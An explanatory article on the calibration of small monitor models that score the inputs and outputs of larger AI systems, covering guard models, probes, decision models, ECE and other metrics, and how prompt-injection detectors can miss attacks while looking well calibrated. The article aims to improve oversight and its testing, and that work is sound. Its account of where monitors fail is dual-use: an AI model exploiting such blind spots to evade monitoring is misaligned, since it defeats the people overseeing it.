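# Can small monitor models' confidence be trusted when they watch larger AI systems?

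## What small monitors are and how they produce a confidence score

A monitor is a model or classifier that scores the inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations of another, larger AI system (the watched model) for risk while that system is in use. The risk score is a number between 0 and 1, the monitor's estimate of how likely the item is to be harmful. Companies that sell access to a large language model often run a monitor alongside it. If the score for a user's request is above a threshold, the company's software blocks the request, cuts off the answer or hands the case to a reviewer.

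When a monitor gives a risk score of 0.93, the actual chance of harm can be close to 93% or a hundred times lower, depending on how the monitor computes its score and how rare harmful requests are.

### Why the monitor is small

The most capable monitor for a large model would be a second large model. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that running a comparably capable model over every interaction could double the cost of the service.

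A check that runs before the answer also delays every reply by its own running time. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, timed several small monitors on WildGuardMix, a public set of prompts with harm labels. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) took 231 milliseconds per prompt and cost about 0.7 US cents per thousand prompts. Kev, a fine-tuned model (0.8 billion parameters), took 98 milliseconds and cost 0.3 cents. Even a tiny classifier can be slow. A logistic regression in the same comparison cost less than either model but took more than five seconds per prompt, because an embedding model with 8 billion parameters had to process the text first. For large generative models, Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives a typical range of half a second to five seconds per decision, though he acknowledges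 that this varies a lot with hardware and input length.

A company would miss most rare harms if it saved money by having a large model check only a small sample of its traffic. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a random 1% sample contains one of them on average, and the other 99 go unchecked.

### Four kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The guard receives an instruction and the conversation, generates a one-word verdict, and adds a category of harm if the verdict is "unsafe". Qwen3Guard is one example. *UniGuard* (2026) introduces another, the same size as Qwen3Guard, that also covers the actions of AI agents and policies that vary between deployments.

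An encoder classifier converts the whole input into a list of numbers in one pass, and a small final layer turns that list into one score per class, without generating any text. Many detectors for prompt injection (text planted in a document or web page to make a model follow a stranger's instructions) are encoder classifiers. For a related task, *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses a version of BERT, an older and quite small text encoder, fine-tuned to output the probability that a message is phishing.

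An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes the watched model's internal activations as input instead of its text. The watched model already computes these numbers while it processes a request, so the classifier is the only extra computation. Only someone with access to the activations can run a probe. Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes were nearly as accurate as a prompted large model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

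Decision models are the newest of the four. A decision model returns a bounded score for a fixed question, such as whether a message tries to override the system's instructions. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first model labelled "System One", in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). A developer sends data with one or more typed questions, and Jev returns a probability for each option. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent it about 346,000 requests for under ten dollars, with a mean delay of 0.36 seconds. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size, so calling it small is an inference from its price and speed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a community index of more than 170 decision models. One of them, Laya, is an open encoder with 421 million parameters, so decision models overlap with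 encoder classifiers.

### How a monitor arrives at a number

Guard models generate words, so someone has to extract a number from them. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The standard method keeps only the logits of the two label words and rescales them to add up to one. Write u for the logit of "unsafe" and v for the logit of "safe":

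risk score = e^u / (e^u + e^v)

This is the softmax function over two options, and it depends only on the gap u − v. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993, so fairly ordinary gaps give scores near the ends of the scale. For several of the guards that Liu and colleagues examined, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%.

The rescaling also discards the probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose a guard puts 0.06 on "unsafe", 0.02 on "safe" and 0.92 on words that are not labels. The formula returns a fairly high score of 0.75, even though the model would most likely have written something other than a label. Deußer and colleagues checked for this loss when they read option probabilities from two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found that the valid options held at least 93% of the probability on 99% of questions. So the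 loss can be negligible, but it needs checking for each model and prompt. Messoudi and Mansar scored Qwen3Guard without this rescaling, using the share of the full vocabulary's probability that fell on spellings of "Unsafe". Two teams can therefore report different scores for the same guard and text.

Writing out reasoning before the verdict can also make a guard's confidence score less informative. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasoned first were at zero or one, while a guard that output only a label gave graded scores. This is probably because the verdict repeats the conclusion the reasoning has already reached, so the final logits don't reflect any earlier doubt.

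An encoder classifier uses the same softmax formula, but its logits come from a final layer that its developers trained for the task. That layer produces logits only for the labels, so there are no other vocabulary tokens to discard.

A linear probe, the simplest type, multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the text, adds a constant, and passes the sum t through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−t). Averaging works poorly when a long document contains one harmful sentence, because that sentence barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. This helps with long inputs, but a longer text has more windows and so more chances of a high value. A score of 0.7 may therefore not mean the same thing for a single sentence as for a whole code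 repository.

A monitor can also be prompted to give its confidence as a number. *ConformalGuard* prompts two general chat models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a phishing probability. This method does not need access to logits, which makes it convenient with commercial models, but the stated probabilities come in coarse steps. If hundreds of messages all receive 0.85, no threshold can separate them.

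A slower method is repeated sampling, in which an engineer runs the monitor on the same item ten times with some randomness switched on and uses the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one and allow only eleven possible scores. The scores are also noisy. If the long-run share is 0.8, the standard error with ten runs is about 0.13. A more fundamental problem is that agreement between runs measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a monitor that wrongly calls a safe item "unsafe" every time gives it a score of 1.0.

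Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turn the question around. An ordinary guard starts from the text and predicts the label. Their LLaDA-Guard starts from each label in turn and measures how well it predicts the text. It builds on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion language model, which means a model that learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of writing from left to right. To score a prompt, the program places the label "unsafe" in view, hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens, and records the log-probability that the model gives to the true tokens in the gaps. It scales that total up to the full length of the prompt, repeats the procedure with other random selections, and averages. Then it does the same with "safe" in view. The score is the difference:

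s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive s means that "unsafe" explains the text better. When the item is a response, the user's prompt stays visible and only the response's tokens are masked, so the score reflects what the watched model wrote rather than how alarming the request was.

Jev's method is not public, but *Commit or Abstain?* describes two open ways to build a similar product. One is to train a model with proper scoring rules, which are loss functions that a model minimises on average only by reporting its true probabilities. The other is to take an existing language model and read the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, much as one would read a guard's probabilities for its label words.

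### Why none of these numbers is automatically a probability of harm

LLaDA-Guard is a good place to see the difficulty, because its derivation states the assumption openly. Lek and colleagues convert s into a probability with the logistic function, and Bayes' rule permits this only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. In general the rule has a second term:

log-odds of harm = s + log( base rate / (1 − base rate) )

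The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. At 50% the second term is zero and the conversion is right. At 1 in 10,000 the term is about −9.2. Take a text with s = 4.6, which the logistic function turns into 0.99. On traffic where one item in 10,000 is harmful, its log-odds are −4.6, and the probability of harm is about 1%. (The likelihoods themselves are estimates too. Each one approximates a lower bound on the true value, and the errors in two lower bounds need not cancel when one subtracts them.)

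Other monitors have the same assumption built in, but it is harder to see. A classifier that fits its training data well learns how common harm is in that data, and developers usually include a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. Lek and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe. Messoudi and Mansar tested their monitors on moderation and safety sets in which 44% to 67% of the items were harmful.

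People or other models assign the label "unsafe" under a written policy, so at best the score estimates the probability that such a labeller would apply that label. The label corresponds closely to actual harm under some policies but not others.

TypeSafe trains Jev to state accurate probabilities, so that answers given a probability of 80%, for example, are right about 80% of the time. Deußer and colleagues found that this held up fairly well for questions with a list of options, but less well for yes/no questions. When they asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.209, while the true share was 0.041. They attribute this to Jev answering each question separately, with no information that only a few of the labels usually apply. On single yes/no questions, Jev's average was slightly too low, at 0.465 against a true share of 0.518, so no single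 correction would fix both formats. *Commit or Abstain?* also cites a finding that Jev's confidence can stay high when the input contains nothing relevant to the question.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A monitor's risk score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe", while its confidence is the probability it assigns to whichever label it chose. A risk score of 0.97 gives the label "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.97, and a risk score of 0.03 gives the label "safe" with the same confidence. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) notes that a test of confidence does not establish that the probability of each option has the right numerical meaning. An operator who acts on the risk score therefore needs a test of the probability of "unsafe".

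Vendors may also use "confidence" for a score that isn't a probability. Deußer and colleagues report that Jev's documentation defines confidence as (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options and p is the highest probability among them. With two options and a top probability of 0.8, the confidence is 0.6, which does not mean a 60% chance of being right.

Calibration is how closely a monitor's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a monitor is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are harmful. Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

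A monitor can rank items well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose a monitor scores every harmful item between 0.96 and 0.99 and every harmless item between 0.91 and 0.95. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.955 separates the two groups without error. But the scores are poor probabilities, since even harmless items get a chance of harm above 90%, and an operator who sets the threshold at 0.5 will flag all traffic. A monitor that gives every item a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate harmful items from harmless ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them in a way that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged but can ruin the calibration.

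Messoudi and Mansar tested a monitor similar to the first one, except that its scores were too low instead of too high. On a prompt-injection set in which half the items were attacks, Qwen3Guard ranked attacks above harmless prompts very well, with an AUROC of 0.968, but its scores were not reliable as probabilities. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was 0.474. With a cut-off of 0.15, it let through nearly everything, and 47.8% of what passed was an attack. When Messoudi and Mansar used labelled data to choose the cut-off, it let through 93% of the harmless prompts, and attacks made up 13.5% of what passed.

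### What rare harm does to the alarms

A monitor has two error rates at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it passes. Reviewers care most about the chance that an alarm is real, which depends on both error rates and on the base rate of harmful items.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 interactions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table compares the monitor's results on this service with its results on a test set where half the items are harmful.

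| | Service traffic | Balanced test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful items | 100 | 500,000 |
| Harmful items caught | 90 | 450,000 |
| Harmful items missed | 10 | 50,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 98.9% |

Both error rates are the same in the two columns. Almost every alarm is real on the test set, but fewer than one in a hundred is real on the service's traffic. Finding 90 harmful interactions there means checking 10,089 alarms, which is one reason companies often pass alarms to a stronger model before a person sees them. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless items.

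Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose thresholds for their probes. This weighting produces a sensible threshold, but it doesn't turn the scores into probabilities.

If the monitor in the example were well calibrated for the service's traffic, its scores would average about 0.009 on the flagged items and 0.0001 over all traffic. Some monitors cannot output numbers that small. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found that Jev returned its probabilities in steps of 0.01, so an item with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 could only score zero or at least 0.01, which is a hundred times too high.

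## Measuring whether a monitor's confidence is calibrated

Testers need many labeled items to check a monitor's calibration, because a single item with a risk score of 0.7 could be harmful or harmless whether or not the monitor is calibrated. They group the items by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its items that are harmful.

### Collecting labelled items

The test items must be ones the developers did not use to train the monitor, correct its scores or choose its threshold. Otherwise the monitor will look better than it is. The items should also resemble the traffic it will monitor, which is difficult to arrange when harm is rare because a random sample will contain very few attacks.

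Reviewers can save work by labeling every high-scoring item but only a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results. If they label one in 100 of the low-scoring items, each of those labels counts 100 times.

Missed attacks are among the low-scored items, and sampling those items gives only a rough estimate of how many there are. If reviewers label a sample of 3,000 low-scored items and find no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share of attacks is still about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. At that limit, a million low-scored items could include 1,000 missed attacks. A tester can measure misses directly by adding a collection of known attacks, but the result depends on how closely those attacks resemble the ones users send.

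### Drawing a reliability diagram

The tester next divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and places each item in a bin by its risk score. Here is a made-up test with 1,000 items and five bins:

| Risk score | Items | Average score | Harmful items | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
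| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of harmful items on the vertical axis. If the monitor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. In this example, the points are slightly above the diagonal on the left and well below it on the right, so the scores are too extreme at both ends. An item scored 0.95 has only a 75% chance of being harmful.

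Some testers place each point at the midpoint of its bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends using the average score instead, because items are rarely spread evenly within a bin. The top bin above has a midpoint of 0.9 but an average score of 0.95, so using the midpoint would understate the gap.

The diagram also needs error bars, or at least the number of items in each bin. The share of 0.48 in the fourth bin comes from 50 items and has a standard error of about 0.07. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) includes the distribution of items across bins alongside its diagrams for this reason. If a monitor gives nearly every item a score close to 0 or 1, the middle bins may contain only a handful of items.

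### Four ways to reduce the diagram to a number

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ over bins of (n_b / N) × |h_b − s_b|

Here N is the total number of items, n_b is the number in bin b, h_b is the fraction of those items that are harmful, and s_b is their average score. For the table above, ECE is 0.076.

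ECE does not show whether a monitor's scores are too high or too low. A monitor that overstates risk wastes reviewers' time and one that understates it lets attacks through, but both can have the same ECE. Leaving out the absolute value gives a signed version. In the example this is −0.036, so the scores are too high on average. The signed version can't replace ECE, because errors in different bins can cancel and bring it to zero.

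Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 items scored 0.81, of which 90% are harmful, and 50 items scored 0.89, of which 80% are harmful. The average score and the share of harmful items are both 0.85. The bin adds nothing to ECE, although every score in it is off by 0.09.

ECE can also understate miscalibration when harm is rare. Lane points out that it measures absolute differences, so it is small whenever the probabilities are small. If a monitor scores a group of items 0.001 and 1% of them are harmful, the score is too low by a factor of ten, but the absolute difference is only 0.009.

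Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = the largest value of |h_b − s_b|

The maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin, is 0.22 in the example. Rai and colleagues consider it especially relevant where mistakes have serious consequences, because an average can hide a range of scores where calibration is very poor. Its weakness is that the largest gap is often in the bin with the fewest items. In the example it comes from a bin of 50, although the top bin has nearly the same gap and four times as many items. If a bin held only three items, all harmless but scored around 0.55, that bin's gap would be about 0.55 and MCE would be at least that large.

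The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the risk score p and the label y, where y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A monitor minimises its expected Brier score by giving each item its true probability of harm. But the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so a poor value doesn't reveal which of them is at fault. It also shrinks when harm is rare. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that scores everything zero has a Brier score of 0.0001, which looks excellent. (Some researchers, including Rai and colleagues, add up the squared errors for both labels, which exactly doubles the result for a two-label monitor.)

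Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, punishes confident mistakes much more heavily:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

With natural logarithms, a harmful item scored 0.5 adds 0.69 to the log-loss sum, one scored 0.01 adds 4.6, and one scored 0.0001 adds 9.2. The squared error for a single item is at most 1.

Monitors with similar ECE can have very different log loss. Lek and colleagues compared guard models on seven safety test sets, and two of them, NVIDIA's NemoGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 4, had almost the same average ECE, at 0.126 and 0.127. Their Brier scores were also fairly close, at 0.104 and 0.127. But NemoGuard's log loss was 0.50 and Llama Guard 4's was 1.69, which is worse than the 0.69 a monitor would get by giving every item an uninformative score of 0.5. The likely reason is a minority of mistakes with scores extremely close to 0 or 1.

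Because of that sensitivity, a single harmful item with a score of exactly zero makes the log loss infinite. This could easily happen with a monitor like Jev, which rounds its probabilities to steps of 0.01. Testers usually avoid this by replacing zero with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. Wrong labels can also inflate the log loss. If a labeller marks a harmless item as harmful and the monitor correctly scores it 0.0001, the monitor still receives a severe penalty.

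### How bins and sample size distort ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor will almost never have a measured ECE of zero, because the share of harmful items in each bin varies by chance, just as a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 25 times in 50 throws. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and that share in each bin, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

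Even a perfectly calibrated monitor will usually have a nonzero ECE on a finite test set, and the size of that error depends on the number of items and bins. Suppose such a monitor scores 500 items, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten bins of 50 items, its expected ECE is about 0.04. With 50 bins of ten items, it is about 0.10. With 50,000 items and ten bins, it falls to about 0.004. Two ECE figures from test sets of very different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

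Using too few bins has the opposite effect and can make ECE too low, because overestimates and underestimates are more likely to cancel out within a wide bin. With a single bin, ECE is the difference between the average score and the base rate. Researchers commonly use 10 to 20 bins. Lane describes a test in which cross-validation, which chooses a setting by checking it on held-out portions of the data, selected 14 bins for 5,000 items. The usual range may therefore be reasonable for a test set of that size, but there is no reason to expect it to suit every monitor.

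On synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that expected calibration error (ECE) with equal-width bins changed by up to 0.02 as the number of bins increased from 5 to 50. This change is small relative to the experiment's ECE of about 0.43, but it could decide whether a monitor with an ECE of 0.03 passes a test.

Testers can also choose bins that each hold the same number of items instead of covering the same range. Equal-width bins may be nearly empty in the middle, which makes their gaps noisy. Equal-count bins avoid this, and Lane cites work showing that they bring the estimate closer to the true value. They work less well when harm is rare. If only 1% of items score above 0.5, ten equal-count bins put all of these in the top bin with many more low-scored items, so testers learn little about whether a score of 0.9 means 90%. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping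 ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) describes a related numerical problem in which the edges of neighbouring bins almost coincide because most scores are extremely close to 0 or 1.

Larger samples help with all of this. Lane reports that reliably detecting a calibration error of 10% takes at least 500 items, and an error of 2% takes 10,000. A debiased version of ECE estimates how much of the measured gap is due to chance and subtracts it. Bootstrapping recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the test set to give an interval around the result. This interval captures sampling noise but not label errors or differences between the test set and real traffic.

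*V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a second classifier that predicts the label from the score, then comparing its predictions with the original scores. For the ordinary absolute-gap form of ECE, this classifier only has to determine whether each score is too high or too low, which is easier than estimating the exact frequency of the label at that score.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, compare neighbouring items instead. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the items by score and multiplies the errors of each adjacent pair:

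rankECE = (1/N) × Σ (y_i − p_i) × (y_(i+1) − p_(i+1))

If the monitor is calibrated, the errors of two neighbours are unrelated and their products average to zero. If the scores in some region are too high, both errors tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. The average estimates the squared form of ECE, so a typical gap of 0.1 appears as 0.01. In Chatterjee and Barber's experiments, which included predicting whether Amazon and Yelp reviews were positive, rankECE was closer to the squared ECE than a binned estimate was.

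RankECE does not fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber show that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without some assumption about how the true frequency changes with the score, because the frequency could jump up and down between scores too close together for any finite sample to separate. Their guarantee for rankECE covers only sampling error, and it is loose. With 10,000 items, the estimate is within about 0.03 of its expected value with 95% probability, but rankECE uses a squared scale, on which a typical gap of 0.17 also appears as about 0.03. The actual error is probably much smaller for most monitors, since the guarantee has to hold for every possible monitor.

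### ECE of the confidence and ECE of the risk score

Researchers use the name ECE for two different quantities. One compares the risk score with the share of harmful items, as in the table above. The other compares the monitor's confidence in its chosen label with the share of labels that are correct. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) calls the confidence version the usual one. Liu and colleagues use it for guard models, as do Lek and colleagues. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines ECE using the probability of the positive label, which for a monitor is the risk score.

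A monitor's confidence in its labels can be calibrated even when its risk scores are not. Suppose a monitor gives 500 items a risk score of 0.8, and 70% of them are harmful. It gives another 500 items a score of 0.2, and 10% of them are harmful. It labels the first group "unsafe" and the second "safe", with a confidence of 0.8 in both cases. It is right about 350 items in the first group and 450 in the second, or 80% of the total, so the expected calibration error (ECE) of its confidence is zero. But both risk scores are 0.1 too high, so their ECE is 0.1.

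This happens because the confidence version puts items scored 0.8 and 0.2 in the same bin. A risk score that is too high makes the monitor overconfident when it labels an item unsafe and underconfident when it labels one safe, and the two errors offset each other. With a label cut-off of 0.5 and matching bins on either side, merging the bins can lower ECE but never raise it. A low ECE for confidence is therefore weak evidence that the risk score is calibrated.

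Having only two labels also leaves half of the bins between 0 and 1 empty, because confidence is never below 0.5. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes this drawback. A tester who specifies ten bins is therefore using only five.

Formulas sometimes mix the two versions. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* defines ECE on the probability of the positive label, but its binned formula compares that probability with the accuracy of the chosen label. Taken literally, the formula would give a calibrated classifier a gap of 0.8 on items scored 0.1, because 90% of its labels for those items are correct. Anyone who compares published ECE figures should check the formula, and preferably the code.

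### Why a low ECE can coexist with many missed attacks

Both versions of ECE normally pool harmful and harmless items. When harm is rare, harmless items get almost all of the weight, so the result depends very little on how well calibrated the monitor is on attacks.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) gives an upper bound on how much a prompt-injection detector's confident misses can add to the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) of its risk score. If m of the N test items are attacks that the detector scored close to zero, they add at most m/N.

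Suppose bin b holds n_b of the N items, including m_b of the m missed attacks. Relabelling those attacks from harmless to harmful raises the bin's share of harmful items by m_b / n_b. ECE weights the bin by n_b / N, so the bin's contribution changes by at most m_b / N. The total change in ECE is therefore at most m/N. This bound approaches zero if harmless traffic grows and the number of missed attacks stays the same.

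The bound allows a high ECE on the balanced sets that many researchers use. For example, if half the items are attacks and the monitor misses 60% of them, m/N is 0.3. The same monitor can get a much lower ECE on real traffic. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.474 on a set where half the items were attacks. If its scores were too low in every bin, as the size of that figure suggests, they averaged about 0.026. On similar traffic with one attack in 10,000, its pooled ECE would be at most about 0.026, even though it would score attacks exactly as before.

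Biswas proposes measures that use only the attacks. Severity is the average of one minus the risk score over the attacks that the monitor misses:

S = (1/m) × Σ over missed attacks of (1 − p_i)

A severity near 1 means the missed attacks had scores near zero, so their scores would give no reason to check them again. Biswas does not report severity for fewer than ten misses.

Attack-only ECE applies the ECE formula to attacks alone. The label is always 1, so every gap has the same direction and the bins make no difference. The formula reduces to something simpler:

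attack-only ECE = 1 − (average risk score of all attacks)

Neither measure changes when a tester adds harmless items to the set.

A monitor can be very well calibrated by pooled ECE and still miss most attacks. For example, a test might have 100,000 items, including 100 attacks. The monitor scores 60 attacks and all 99,900 harmless items 0.01, and it scores the other 40 attacks 0.99. The low bin then holds 99,960 items with an average score of 0.01, but the share of attacks in it is 0.0006, a gap of 0.0094. The pooled ECE is also about 0.0094 because the high bin holds only 40 items. With a threshold anywhere between the two scores, the monitor misses 60% of the attacks, with a severity of 0.99 and an attack-only ECE of about 0.60.

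The next table compares this monitor with two others on the same items. One is identical except that it scores all 100 attacks 0.99. The other scores every item 0.001, the base rate, and flags nothing.

| | Catches 40 attacks | Catches all 100 | Scores everything 0.001 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled ECE | 0.0094 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
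| Log loss | 0.0128 | 0.0101 | 0.0079 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Miss rate | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Severity | 0.99 | no misses | 0.999 |
| Attack-only ECE | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

The monitor that catches every attack has a slightly higher pooled ECE than the one that misses 60, because the low score of 0.01 is too high for harmless items and the missed attacks raise the actual attack rate in the low bin slightly closer to 0.01. The two ECEs differ by 0.0006, exactly Biswas's limit of m/N.

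The useless monitor in the last column has the best pooled ECE and the best log loss. Scores of 0.01 on nearly 100,000 harmless items add more to the total log loss than scores of 0.001 on 100 attacks. The Brier score ranks the three monitors correctly, but all its values round to 0.00 at two decimal places.

Severity and attack-only ECE also have limits. A missed attack always scores below the threshold t, so its severity is always above 1 − t. With a threshold of 0.004, any miss has a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and so reports the threshold next to each severity and checks how far below it the missed attacks score.

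A more basic objection is that attack-only ECE doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A perfectly calibrated monitor might score half its items 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Nine in ten attacks would then score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, giving an attack-only ECE of 0.18 even though every score is an accurate probability. In the 100,000-item example, a score of 0.01 is, if anything, too high, since only six in 10,000 items with that score are attacks. That monitor is dangerous because it can't distinguish most attacks from ordinary text, which is a failure of discrimination.

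Biswas's measures are still just as useful, because an operator who sees a score of 0.01 will let the item through whatever the cause, and severity shows how little warning the scores give. But a high attack-only ECE does not by itself show that correcting the scores would help. No correction that depends only on the score can separate the 60 missed attacks from the harmless items, because they all have the same score.

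These measures also leave out harmless items, so they are only meaningful alongside the false-alarm rate. A monitor that scores everything 1 has no misses and an attack-only ECE of zero, but it flags all traffic.

Lek and colleagues use a simpler measure, the overconfident error rate, which is the share of all items that the monitor labels wrongly with a confidence above 90%. It includes both false alarms and misses, and it doesn't depend on bins. But like ECE, it is averaged over every item, so it can be low when harm is rare even if the monitor confidently misses most attacks. In the 100,000-item example, all 60 misses have a confidence of 0.99, and the overconfident error rate is 0.06%. Among the attacks alone, it is 60%. Testers should therefore calculate it separately for harmful and harmless items.

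### What a monitor's report should contain

Biswas recommends publishing severity and an attack-only calibration error for any detector meant for real use, and Rai and colleagues argue that no single calibration measure is enough. A report that lets an operator judge the scores would include:

- A reliability diagram for the risk score, with the number of harmful and harmless items in each bin.
- Pooled ECE, with a note of whether it uses the risk score or the confidence, the number and type of bins, the size of the test set, its base rate and a bootstrap interval.
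- The Brier score and log loss, next to the values for a constant score equal to the base rate, and the number that replaced any zeros.
- AUROC, and the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the operator will use, along with the share of attacks among the items that pass.
- Severity, with the threshold and the number of misses behind it, and attack-only ECE.
- The overconfident error rate for harmful items and for harmless items.

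The attack figures also need confidence intervals. If a monitor misses 60 of 100 attacks, its measured miss rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. Adding harmless items to the test doesn't narrow that interval.

The separate counts of harmful and harmless items are probably the most useful part, because readers can recalculate the pooled measures from them for a different base rate. If a service expects one attack in 10,000 items instead of one in 1,000, its operator can divide the attack count in every bin by about ten, leave the harmless counts alone, and recompute the frequencies. In the example, the share of attacks among items scored 0.01 would fall from 0.06% to 0.006%. This assumes that the service's attacks and harmless items resemble those in the test.

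## What tests of existing monitors have found

### Average calibration error in guard models

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published an early broad test of guard models' calibration. They ran nine open guard models on 12 public datasets of prompts and responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". They left out commercial moderation services because users can't simply read their scores as probabilities.

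Every guard was poorly calibrated on average, which Liu and colleagues define as an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.10. Six of the nine guards can label prompts, and their average ECE on prompts ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the original Llama Guard. On responses, the average ECE ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for a classifier from the HarmBench project. These guards date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

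In September 2026, Lek and colleagues reported lower averages for 13 guard models on seven datasets. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest, at 0.0875, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 0.095 and WildGuard at 0.109. Qwen3Guard averaged 0.138 with 8 billion parameters and 0.166 with 0.6 billion. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were in both tests and their averages fell too, so the drop since 2024 isn't clear evidence of progress.

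LLaDA-Guard's lead in average ECE is also less solid than it looks. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. Another dataset, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Without PHTest, the gap between LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard would shrink by about half, with averages of 0.077 and 0.088.

Lek and colleagues attribute the better calibration to scoring the whole text under each label instead of predicting one word. Scoring the whole text gave better rankings and more accurate labels than having the same trained model predict the label directly, but this comparison didn't cover calibration. The training data or the underlying model could therefore account for some of the improvement in calibration. Noise in the score can also contribute to a guard's error. On a validation set, LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration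 error (ECE) fell when it averaged scores over several random selections of hidden words instead of using one.

### The same monitor on different data

A monitor's average ECE is a poor guide to its calibration on a particular dataset. In the 2024 test, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.681 on HarmBench's harmful requests. In the 2026 test, Granite Guardian 2B's ECE ranged from 0.033 on XSTest-Response, a set of model responses, to 0.654 on PHTest.

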